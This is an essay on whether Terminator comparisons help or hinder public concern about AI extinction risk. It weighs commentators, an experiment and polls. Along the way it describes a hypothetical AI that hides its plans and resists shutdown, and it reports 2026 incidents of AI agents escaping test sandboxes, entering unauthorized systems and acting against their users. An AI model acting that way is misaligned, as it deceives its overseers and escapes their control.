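If the first four premises are true, an obvious remedy is to tell people that AI risk is not like *The Terminator*. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, did this in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* (2014), an article for The Conversation. He wrote that the risks "in no way resemble the popular image of the Terminator". The machine is strong, armoured and relentless, but it lacks extreme intelligence, the one feature people need to worry about. In an interview in Metro US's *Will the rise of artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?*, he called the Terminator "an armored bear".

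Armstrong explains the importance of intelligence by comparing people with chimpanzees. A human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, but there are billions of people with industry and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees with basic wooden tools. The survival of many species now depends on what people decide. He then imagines a spam filter that becomes intelligent and powerful. It could cut spam by having all spammers killed, shutting down the internet, or having everyone killed. While it was still weak, it would have a reason to hide such plans, because it could not achieve its goal if someone turned it off.

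His contrast is accurate for the android that Schwarzenegger plays, but much less so for Skynet, which a character in the film describes as "a new order of intelligence". Like Skynet, the spam filter ends up killing people who stand in its way. A listener who remembers Skynet could reasonably ask how they differ, and skluug bases a reply to Piper on this point.

Speakers who say AI risk is unlike the films differ on what the films get wrong. Harris mainly rejects the idea that AI would be malicious. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) reports his comparison with ants, which people do not hate but will harm when they get in the way. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that there would be much of a fight. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he does not expect "marching robot armies with glowing red eyes", because something smarter than people would find a way to kill them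 quickly and reliably. He thinks the reality would be worse than the film, but someone who hears only that AI risk is "not like *The Terminator*" could easily conclude that it would be milder.

A Vox article by the journalist Dylan Matthews, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier," shows another way a denial can mislead. Much of it describes two scenarios by Paul Christiano, a researcher who studies how to give AI the goals its makers intend. In the second scenario, AI systems seek influence because it helps them achieve almost any goal. People come to rely on the systems, the systems fail, and society breaks down. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, and described machines that keep giving advice after the breakdown and some people who still follow it.

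Christiano had meant influence over resources in general, and in a comment that skluug quotes, he gives control of the military as a central example. He adds that his second scenario "really is more like Terminator". He was unsure whether Matthews contrasted the scenario with the film because he had misread it, or started with the contrast and read the scenario to fit. According to skluug, Matthews also got the film wrong by saying that people built Skynet to slaughter others. In a reply under skluug's post, a commenter who is evidently Matthews accepts the correction about influence and admits that he had not seen *The Terminator* for a while. One article can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a writer who is determined to separate a warning from a film can leave out part of the warning.

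Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the journalist Danny Fortson that he won't give an interview until the publication agrees not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Fortson found this a little ironic, because Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and politicians. Russell's position is consistent if he objects to one misleading image and not to fiction in general. He chose drones to illustrate the danger he had in mind, while newspaper editors use the Terminator because everyone recognizes it.

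These speakers give reasons to think AI risk differs from the film, but they don't show that audiences respond better after hearing those reasons. Researchers could test the fifth premise by adding a denial to a warning for half of the participants and comparing how concerned the two groups become. The denial might backfire by reminding people of a film they had not been thinking of. Yudkowsky himself had warned in 2007 that opening with a refutation of *The Terminator* frames the discussion around the film.

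### Ridicule and reasoned disagreement

When people mention a film instead of giving an argument, that clearly supports the charge that the films trivialize the risk. The support is less clear when they also give an argument, because they would still have their reasons if the films did not exist.

Green's remark about "people who saw Terminator too many times" belongs with the first charge. Green attributes a belief to the films its holders have watched but doesn't say what is wrong with the belief. Drezner answered that the AI safety community had grown a great deal, and pointed to the March 2023 open letter in which prominent technologists asked for a six-month pause in AI development. One of them, Elon Musk, had first signed a similar letter in 2015.

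*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than thirty dismissive labels that critics have applied to worry about AI risk. Some refer to fiction, such as "Terminator-like fantasies" and "a Frankenstein complex", but most do not, including "luddite", "alarmism", "technopanic" and "crypto-religious". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the risk is serious, gathered the labels to illustrate hostility, so they are not a representative sample. Still, they suggest that people who want to mock the warnings have plenty of material without the films.

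Yampolskiy also quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". Naming the two groups together made the futurists sound less serious. But the panel's members had reviewed earlier writing on whether computers might design ever more intelligent computers, so their scepticism was not based only on the link with fiction.

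After Coxon's resignation, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, came closer to ridiculing the arguments for doom. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, he says they are unsound, calls them "sci-fi", and says they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He adds that they help AI companies recruit certain people. That gives the companies a motive to repeat the arguments, but it doesn't show a mistake in them.

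Donald Trump dismissed the same warnings without mentioning a film. Mason (2026) reports in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* that when journalists asked the president whether he had any concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead that China might win the race to develop AI. NDTV's *“SICK Conspiracy”: Trump Rejects “Hoax” Warnings AI Could End Humanity* recounts that the following Monday he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigation into his election campaign's ties with Russia. A powerful official can thus reject the warnings for political reasons, and disowning *The Terminator* seems unlikely to change his mind.

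Other sceptics gave arguments that someone could try to answer. The Los Angeles Times quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, as saying that predictions of extinction look like expert forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because each relies on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out these threats, but concluded that all three require human action and that anyone who tried would face significant constraints. They thought that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, though this might change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or gained unauthorized access.

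In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, and says that a wrong temperature or a step out of order ruins the result. If making a virus were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too.

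Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests in the same article that a superintelligent system could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. This answers the objection that software can't do physical work, but not Xing's objection, because the person would still have to get every step right. Larsen and Xing mainly disagree about how far greater intelligence can replace trial and error in a laboratory, which they can discuss without referring to films.

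A writer can ridicule predictions of AI doom and also give reasons for doubting them. The Los Angeles Times columnist brings up the *Terminator* films and accuses the media of running with the "doomball", but then relies on Vermeer's arguments. Lee compares predictions of doom with Hollywood plots, but also gives a separate reason for doubting each convention. A count of dismissals that mention a film would therefore overstate how many depend on the film.

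### Zador and LeCun on the drive to dominate

People who make the exaggeration charge also want the public to stop thinking about *The Terminator*, but for the opposite reason. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun write that people "dramatically overestimate" the threat of an accidental AI takeover. They begin with HAL and Skynet, and describe it as almost a natural law of science fiction that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive.

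Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, does not supply the goal. Among the often violent primates from which people evolved, intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance and reproduce, so people now assume that intelligence and dominance go together. But AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Male elephants do fight for dominance, and orangutans live largely alone. Zador and LeCun infer that the desire to dominate is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

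This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a clever machine must want power for its own sake, but a weaker one to the two-step worry, which doesn't require such a desire. Even Armstrong's spam filter has a reason to resist being switched off, though it has no survival instinct and no testosterone. In his conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky compares such a system to a conman who gets no pleasure from people's false beliefs but encourages those beliefs because he wants money.

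Zador and LeCun's argument also assumes that people can set an AI's goals reliably. They say Asimov recognized in his First Law that intelligence can serve the goals people give it. Yudkowsky objects that the law was a plot device, and that Asimov would have had no stories if it had worked. Every order carries some tiny chance that a human will come to harm, so a robot that always put the First Law first would never obey an order.

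Both sides can cite events since then. NDTV reports that OpenAI's models broke out of supposedly secure testing spaces, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. These models had no evolutionary history, so a system does not need one to do serious harm that its makers did not intend. But the reported events can also be explained without a drive to dominate, and the Los Angeles Times columnist argues that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and stopped watching closely. On his reading, the danger comes from careless people, which is close to Zador and LeCun's prediction that "we will have only ourselves to blame".

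The essay offers little evidence about what films do. Zador and LeCun say that power-hungry robots seem to worry people most, but they cite no survey, and they attribute the confusion to human evolution more than to Hollywood. Their argument about AI does not depend on whether *The Terminator* has frightened anyone.

### Skynet as a charismatic threat

Agar and Vilaça blame the films more directly. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who meant a quality that sets a person apart and leads others to treat him as having exceptional or even supernatural powers. They extend the idea to events, and their main example of a charismatic extinction threat is Skynet. Conservationists see a similar problem with animals, since the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and much less about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered.

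Agar and Vilaça explain why this matters by citing the psychologist Elke Weber, who wrote that people have a "finite pool of worry". If the pool is fixed, more worry about one thing means less about another. They fear that people who worry too much about Skynet will worry too little about climate change, which to people in rich countries can look like bad weather and turbulence on holiday flights.

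To decide when a change in worry is justified, they distinguish two kinds of cause. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that climate damage is increasing faster than expected. An extrinsic cause changes how much people worry without providing such evidence. *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus infects humanity, is an extrinsic cause. It led viewers to ask whether the *Cordyceps* fungus could really infect people, although related species do not invade any fish, amphibians or mammals. Documented infections in mice would be an intrinsic cause for more worry.

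This distinction matches the likelihood ratio, which differs from 1 for an intrinsic cause but is normally close to 1 for a film. A film should therefore leave the estimate where it was. Agar and Vilaça guess that ChatGPT's abilities justified a bit more worry about superintelligence, and that extrinsic causes account for part of the increase in worry that followed. They mention a public conversation in 2023 between Musk and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in which *The Terminator* led to the subject of superintelligence.

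Their conclusion that people may worry too much does not follow from this alone. It depends on how much worry is justified, and Agar and Vilaça say they offer no analysis of how likely superintelligence is or how soon it might come. They also accept that an extrinsic cause can improve matters. If people worry too little about the climate, a popular film with no new evidence could bring their worry closer to the right level. The same could be true of AI. If the evidence justified 20 units of worry and people started with 5, a film that raised their worry to 15 would bring them closer to the right level, even though it gave them a bad reason to worry.

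Films are also not the only outside influence on how people see AI risk. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Philip Ball blamed the AI industry for imposing the story that AI could destroy humanity. One of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed to the vivid thought experiments in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, and said that a danger that is easy to talk about is not necessarily the greatest one. If people do worry too much, researchers would have to separate the effect of *The Terminator* from the effects of company statements and popular books.

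There is some evidence that academic writing about AI shares the films' assumptions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers link loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness. According to one, AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality, much as Skynet becomes self-aware and then fights back. But a shared assumption does not show that the writers got it from a film. The review also leaves out blogs and books, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge dominate the debate, so it may miss the best arguments for the risk. Neither the paperclip example nor Wiener's bottle factory depends on a machine becoming conscious.

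### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

People often claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Zador and LeCun say the same of the Terminator scenario, and name automated weapons and lost jobs among the neglected risks. If this part of the exaggeration charge is right, people who have just read about extinction should become less concerned about immediate harms.

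Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and let nobody take part twice.

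They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

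The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. If they distracted people from those harms, the effect would be negative. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

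| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
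| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, but only one of the six is statistically significant after the correction. The negative effect, on the impact of immediate harms in the second study, narrowly misses significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Fear of extinction may crowd out concern about bias or lost jobs, but reading five headlines did not consistently have that effect.

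Hoes had no obvious wish to defend warnings about extinction. She announced the result by saying that people prioritize current threats over "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepted the finding but called that phrase inappropriate. She worded her statement in the University of Zurich's press release carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

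The experiments do not settle the question for films. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas a film lasts two hours and people may remember it for decades. Participants could also rate themselves more worried about one danger without rating themselves less worried about another. A legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose, so extinction could still displace other subjects even if voters can worry about several dangers at once.

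The results also bear only indirectly on Agar and Vilaça, whose main concern was climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but the effects they report in the article concern harms from AI. At least for AI, their findings are consistent with a pool of worry that can grow, which Agar and Vilaça allow for in principle. A person who reads that AI might kill everyone may reasonably become more suspicious of AI in general.

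### Whether both charges can be true

Both charges are claims about cause and effect, so each compares a person's concern with what it would have been without the films. Call her concern without them *c*<sub>0</sub>, her actual concern *c*<sub>1</sub>, and the level that the evidence justifies *w*:

trivialization: *c*<sub>1</sub> < *c*<sub>0</sub>

exaggeration: *c*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> > *w*

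Both charges can easily be true of different people, but not of one person at one time about one danger, because that person's concern can't be both lower and higher than it would have been without the films. Suppose that everyone would have put the risk at 20% without the films, and that the evidence justifies 20%. If the films lower half the population's estimates to 10% and raise the other half's to 30%, each charge is true of half the people, while the average stays at 20%.

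The level *w* matters because a person can worry too much even though the films have made her worry less. If she would have put the risk at 40% without the films, they lowered her estimate to 30%, and the evidence justifies 5%, she still overestimates the risk, but not because of the films. Evidence that the public overestimates or underestimates AI risk is therefore not enough to support the corresponding charge against the films.

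Some people will seem to fit both charges because their answers depend on which risk they are asked about and when. A viewer might overestimate the chance of a war against armed robots and underestimate the chance that a useful system quietly pursues the wrong goal. She might also laugh at a warning when she first hears it, then lie awake over it after a news report about escaped AI agents. If researchers asked her only whether she was "worried about AI," her answer would not show these differences.

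## The case that familiar films help people take warnings seriously

People who ask whether AI risk is "like *The Terminator*" already have a rough idea of the danger, and answering no may take that idea away without replacing it. In March 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, skluug argued on the blog Infinite Clout that people who warn about AI should accept the comparison.

### Two shared premises

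Skluug reduces the film and the real worry to the same two claims: people may eventually build an AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Anyone who can follow the plot has understood both. Skluug also calls the claims "obviously at least plausible" and says this is why so many popular stories feature a rogue AI. That explanation is doubtful, since vampire stories are popular too and few people find vampires plausible. But the advice doesn't depend on it. If the listener already understands the two claims, the speaker can go straight to the reasons for believing them, which need not come from the film.

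Some critics object that Skynet hates people, whereas a real AI would harm them only as a means to an end. Skluug replies that they have misremembered the plot. In both films, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, not because it hates them. Safety researchers would call this an example of instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would share a reason to prevent a shutdown. Skluug suspects the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program calls humanity a plague in an impassioned speech.

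Suppose a speaker says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, then explains that a very capable machine might kill everyone to protect its goals. Her listener may wonder whether he has misunderstood her or whether she is hiding something. Skluug points out that people find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, so a warning about the same event will sound silly whether or not the speaker disowns the film. Skluug recommends admitting with good humour that the idea sounds crazy, and then standing by it.

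Skluug also called the denial "fundamentally dishonest", guessing that speakers deny the likeness to avoid looking silly, not because they think it is false. Skluug later withdrew this charge as too idealistic, because people can reasonably disagree about whether one thing is "like" another, and a speaker often has only a moment to make an impression. Skluug was right to withdraw it, since Yudkowsky is reporting what he believes when he says that he doesn't expect robot armies. The argument about confused listeners still stands, but it is a prediction about how people react, and skluug gives no examples of listeners who reacted that way.

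Skluug hopes that advocates can use the films' fame, and cites the asteroid films that the philosopher Toby Ord connects with political support for asteroid preparedness. But skluug also asks how one of the most famous threats in fiction could still be among the most neglected in reality, nearly 40 years after *The Terminator* came out. If the film had prepared people to take the risk seriously, one might expect more of them to have taken it seriously by 2022. Skluug answers that many people convince themselves that the fictional problem and the real one have nothing in common. Another possible explanation is that knowing the story does little to make people act.

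### The catastrophe offscreen

In Slow Boring, Yglesias made skluug's argument more precise. He says the useful part of the films is the nuclear war that Skynet starts offscreen, not the androids. He warns that if the speaker doesn't explain this, someone who hears that *The Terminator* is about catastrophic AI risk and pictures a strong android in a leather jacket firing a shotgun will understandably take the speaker for an idiot.

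He argues that people like to watch and discuss films full of exciting scenes, so a film can introduce the subject to people whom no book would reach. He doesn't claim that the films explain the problem well. He says Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does it better, but that most people won't read it, and he admits that he only skimmed it himself.

Yglesias also thinks the series illustrates why the problem is hard for governments. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet. In the third film, she turns out to have only delayed the war. He finds this realistic, because the American military competes with those of Russia and China, and none of them will stop while the others continue. A national ban on AI research, he writes, would mean "passing the baton to China". He concludes that somebody has to work out how to build a safe superintelligence.

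The point about rivalry doesn't depend on Sarah Connor, so the film only illustrates it. The conclusion is less secure, because Slow Boring considers only what the United States could do alone. A ban in one country helps its rivals, but an agreement that all the rivals could verify might not.

### Does the sceptics' annoyance show that the films are useful?

In his most unusual argument, Yglesias treats complacent AI researchers' annoyance at films such as *The Terminator* as "good evidence" that worried researchers should embrace them. He quotes a BBC article, according to which such films can create misplaced fears of all-powerful AI, much as *Jaws* gave people mistaken ideas about sharks. In that article, Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in London, says, "The reality is, that's not going to happen."

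The reasoning seems to be that sceptics dislike the films because the films make people concerned about AI, which is what worried researchers want. But experts often dislike films for getting their field wrong. Doctors complain about hospital dramas whether or not the dramas change how patients behave. And even if the films do alarm people, it may be about the wrong thing.

Suppose sceptics would complain with probability 0.8 if the films gave people a sound grasp of the danger. They would probably complain just as much if the films only made people afraid of armed androids. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the complaints are not evidence of whether the films inform people or mislead them.

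Sceptics' complaints about the films are slightly better evidence against the trivialization charge. If the films made people laugh at AI risk, sceptics would have less reason to object to them, so the probability of their complaints might be only 0.4, compared with 0.8 if the films help. That gives a ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2 in favour of the view that the films help. However, people who take the risk seriously, including Piper, Yudkowsky and Russell, have complained about the films too. If the probability of their complaints is 0.3 when the films help and 0.6 when they trivialize the risk, the ratio is 0.5. Treating the two sets of complaints as independent evidence, the combined ratio is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. These figures are invented, but anyone who counts the sceptics' complaints as evidence also has to count those of people who take the risk seriously.

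Both groups are also reporting only what they think films do to other people. Yglesias's case would be stronger if sceptics had found in conversation that people who knew the films asked better questions about AI.

### What the comparison leaves out

Most of *The Terminator* is about a time-travelling assassin, a threat nobody should take seriously. Skluug accepts this but thinks that people who ask about the film plainly mean the part in which machines exterminate humanity. Yglesias suspects that casual viewers mainly remember the android, which is hard to reconcile with Skluug's view. A speaker can't tell which part a listener has in mind without asking, but she can name the part she means.

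The fair fight between people and machines in *Terminator* is a bigger problem. Skynet is supposed to be "a new order of intelligence", but its machines never do anything especially clever, and human fighters hold out against them for years. Skluug explains that there would be no film if people stood no chance, and says it is accurate to call AI risk "worse than *Terminator*", but not "unlike" it.

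The wars in these films affect what people think should be done about AI, as well as how bad they think the outcome would be. Someone who imagines a long war may assume that armies can put things right after AI turns on people. If people would lose almost at once, only prevention can help. One reader of skluug's post complained that the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes they give to it. Skluug answered that nobody would be comfortable with having to fight robot armies, so the image doesn't make the danger seem trivial. That is true, but someone alarmed by the image could still hope that better weapons would be enough.

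Several readers objected that the films place the danger in androids, when it comes from intelligence, which needs no body. Skluug admitted that ignoring this had been the most glaring hole in the post, but argued that any specific route to an AI takeover is improbable, so a speaker who insists on a realistic one may have to defend every detail. Robots, on Skluug's account, are an especially unlikely route, but people can picture them easily. However, a route that is easy to picture also seems likelier than it is. Yglesias has a better reply. The BBC article points out that AI systems were a long way from being able to control a body. Yglesias calls this a red herring, because Skynet does its damage by launching missiles, which a computer can obviously do.

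Some routes to disaster look nothing like Skynet. Skluug says *The Terminator* fits a scenario associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which one AI quickly becomes capable enough to endanger humanity, and notes that Christiano also compared one of his scenarios to the film. But a gradual loss of human oversight has no moment when the machines attack, and a government that uses AI for mass surveillance may have complete control of that AI. After a reader raised surveillance, skluug agreed that the post should have specified existential risk from AI with the wrong goals. Someone who worries mainly about surveillance should say that their concern isn't like *The Terminator*.

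### Engineers, officials and voters

Even an accurate comparison to a film may put off the people whose help matters most. One reader argued that engineers and policy staff have to decide quickly whether an idea is worth their time, and that many of them already doubted the warnings. If the idea looks silly, they won't listen to the explanation. They may also suspect that the speaker is worried because of the film.

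Skluug replied that the right audience depends on how hard the problem is. If the companies that build advanced AI can make it safe themselves, or with help from universities and non-profit groups, voters matter little and speakers should avoid anything that repels engineers. If the work needs public money on the scale of green-energy subsidies or the Apollo programme, voters matter too, and they need an explanation they can follow. Skluug thought that in 2022 the work had reached universities and non-profits but not governments. Skluug conceded that public interest in climate change followed agreement among experts. If the same is true of AI risk, advocates would have to persuade the engineers before the public.

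Experts and the general public are harder to address separately than this suggests. Skluug thought that many experts hesitate to work on AI safety because the job would seem strange to their friends and families. An engineer who finds the film comparison embarrassing at work may still need it to explain the job to friends and family who don't know the technical arguments. A speaker on national television reaches engineers and voters together, so she can't give each group a different answer.

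Another reader, who had often explained AI risk, reported that the film comparison rarely made the idea less plausible to listeners. Most easily separated the time travel and the robots from the main concern, especially if the reader pointed out the differences straight away. The comparison made the risk feel real instead of like a thought experiment. This testimony directly supports the preparation claim, but it comes from one person, who may not have noticed when listeners politely lost interest.

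### Three answers to "like *The Terminator*?"

A speaker can deny that AI risk resembles *Terminator*, accept the comparison with a correction, or set the film aside and argue from current evidence. Piper chose denial on *The Weeds*, and suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison. Philip Morris fits a danger that comes from a business's disregard for the harm it does, but it leaves out the possibility that a machine acts on its own goals, so it describes the existential risk less accurately than Skynet does. Denial also loses listeners' attention. Skluug worried that people who hear "no, not like *Terminator*" have nothing to picture. Still, denial may be the best choice for a speaker with thirty seconds and an audience of officials who find the film ridiculous.

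Yglesias wrote a sample conversation in Slow Boring to show how a researcher might accept the comparison to a film and then correct it. An AI safety researcher tells a stranger that his team develops and tests ways to keep highly intelligent future computers from pursuing goals that would destroy humanity. The stranger asks whether he means like the Terminator. "Basically!" the researcher says, and explains that he is worried about the part where Skynet is supposed to plan the country's defence and decides that humanity is the threat, not about androids in the streets with shotguns. When the stranger says this sounds weird, the researcher agrees. He adds that blowing up the company, as Sarah Connor tries to do, wouldn't work, because nobody can kill every computer scientist in the world. Then he recommends Bostrom's book.

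In a reply short enough for small talk, the researcher answers the question, immediately corrects the most misleading image and concedes that the idea is strange. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future says that people trusted the defence network to run everything, but he never mentions an instruction to plan against threats. Yglesias added that mistaken goal, which improves the story a little and makes it a good example. However, the stranger may remember only "Basically!" The researcher also gives the stranger no reason to believe him apart from the book, which most people won't read.

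The third answer gives people such reasons. A participant in an online discussion of how to introduce AI risk described starting with the fact that nobody really knows what is going on inside machine-learning systems and that people are bad at giving them the right goals, then explaining that people are going to let these systems make more and more decisions. Speakers now have better material, because in 2026 AI agents under test got into real computer systems that nobody had authorized them to enter. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) also reports that METR, a non-profit group that measures AI capabilities, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against what their users intended.

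Current evidence is the most accurate of the three because listeners can check it, but it doesn't prove the whole claim. If an agent breaks into a company to find the answers to a test, that shows it will break rules to reach a goal. The speaker still has to argue that a future AI could defeat humanity. This answer also takes more attention to follow, since listeners may need to learn what stolen credentials or an isolated test environment are. A person who asked about *The Terminator* may feel that the speaker has dodged the question.

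The second and third answers can be combined. A speaker could agree that the danger resembles Skynet in one respect, since an AI system may work against the people who run it, and then describe a small-scale incident in which an agent did so. The speaker would mention the film in one sentence and rely on the incident to persuade people. In 2022, speakers had few such incidents to describe, so they had more reason to rely on the film than they do now.

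### Film comparisons after the 2026 incidents

Reporters cited films as soon as OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in. Some people began calling 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day", according to WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press feature. It opens by saying that James Cameron "did warn us", and calls the break-in a told-you-so moment for researchers who had warned of an existential threat. But it then adds that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

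This accepts the warnings, with a correction, instead of mocking them, but it gives the film too much credit. The feature says that Skynet now "looks more like a forecast", and later repeats the legend that the idea for *The Terminator* came to Cameron in a fever dream. If so, the film contained no information about AI. With so many stories about rogue machines, one of them was likely to resemble whatever eventually happened.

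Other coverage used films in a similar way. The Los Angeles Times described loss of control as a problem that AI experts and Hollywood scriptwriters had addressed for decades and that "may have just happened". It then explained that the agents had broken rules while pursuing a goal set by humans, which was to find the answer to a question. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI agent’s startling cyberhack* (2026), a columnist complained that comparisons with the *Terminator* films had swamped the public. He conceded that the event wasn't the equivalent of Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, but predicted that it wouldn't be the last time an AI agent broke out. His column suggests that people can reject the film comparison and still take the danger seriously.

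The Romanian site HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* (2026) ("Has 'Skynet Day' come without us noticing?") reported suspicion of OpenAI among some computer scientists and security specialists, and also called the danger real. Its film comparisons follow the Associated Press feature almost word for word, so it isn't independent evidence of how reporters reacted.

These writers all took the incident seriously, as the preparation claim predicts. But they were describing something that had already happened, and they might have been just as serious if Cameron had never made a film. The people who mocked "sci-fi" thinking after Coxon's resignation in September were talking about predictions of extinction. Comparing an event to a film may therefore help people take it seriously when everyone accepts that it happened, but still lead them to mock it when it is only a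 forecast. The evidence for this pattern is a handful of articles, which is too few to establish it.

People also use the comparison loosely. WTOP News applies it to the escaped agents, to autonomous weapons and to Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants. One Reddit user responded to the news about Lavender with "Skynet is Here". But the Israeli military says that its analysts examine the targets independently, and critics of Lavender mostly object to what people do with its lists, which is a different problem from a system escaping its operators' control.

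Officials have used the film as well. The feature quotes General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning that machines might make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. He used the film to raise a serious question, but about weapons, and ten years before the break-in. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to create a single point from which they could shut their AI down. The idea recalls Skynet's operators trying to pull the plug, but people switched off dangerous machines long before the film came out in 1984, so the resemblance doesn't show that any legislator got the idea from it.

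### Opinion polls before and after

Polls might show whether the incidents and their film comparisons changed many minds, but few included the same question before and after July. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers 2021 and late June 2026, just before the break-in. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares September with March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has results going back to 2023, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos polling question about AI's effect on society, used since March 2026.

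| Poll | American adults who say that | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov, liberals | they are concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov, conservatives | they are concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | little different (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
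| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

Pew's rise came before the break-in, so the break-in can't explain it. The Quinnipiac comparison spans July but shows little change. The three-point increase in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be chance. The poll surveyed 1,277 people in September, and if the August sample was about as large, random sampling alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

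The liberals' increase of 19 points is much too large for that, but it built up over three years in which much happened besides film comparisons. Conservatives have had the same chance to see *The Terminator*, and their concern hardly moved. Other polls have found a similar political divide. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI are very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Familiarity with the films can't by itself explain why liberals' concern rose so much more, though it might have made them readier to believe warnings from people they trusted.

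The age difference in concern about AI doesn't fit a simple film effect either. An AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30, who were born after the first two *Terminator* films, than among people 60 or over (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But younger people may have watched the films at home, and may have other reasons for concern, such as their job prospects.

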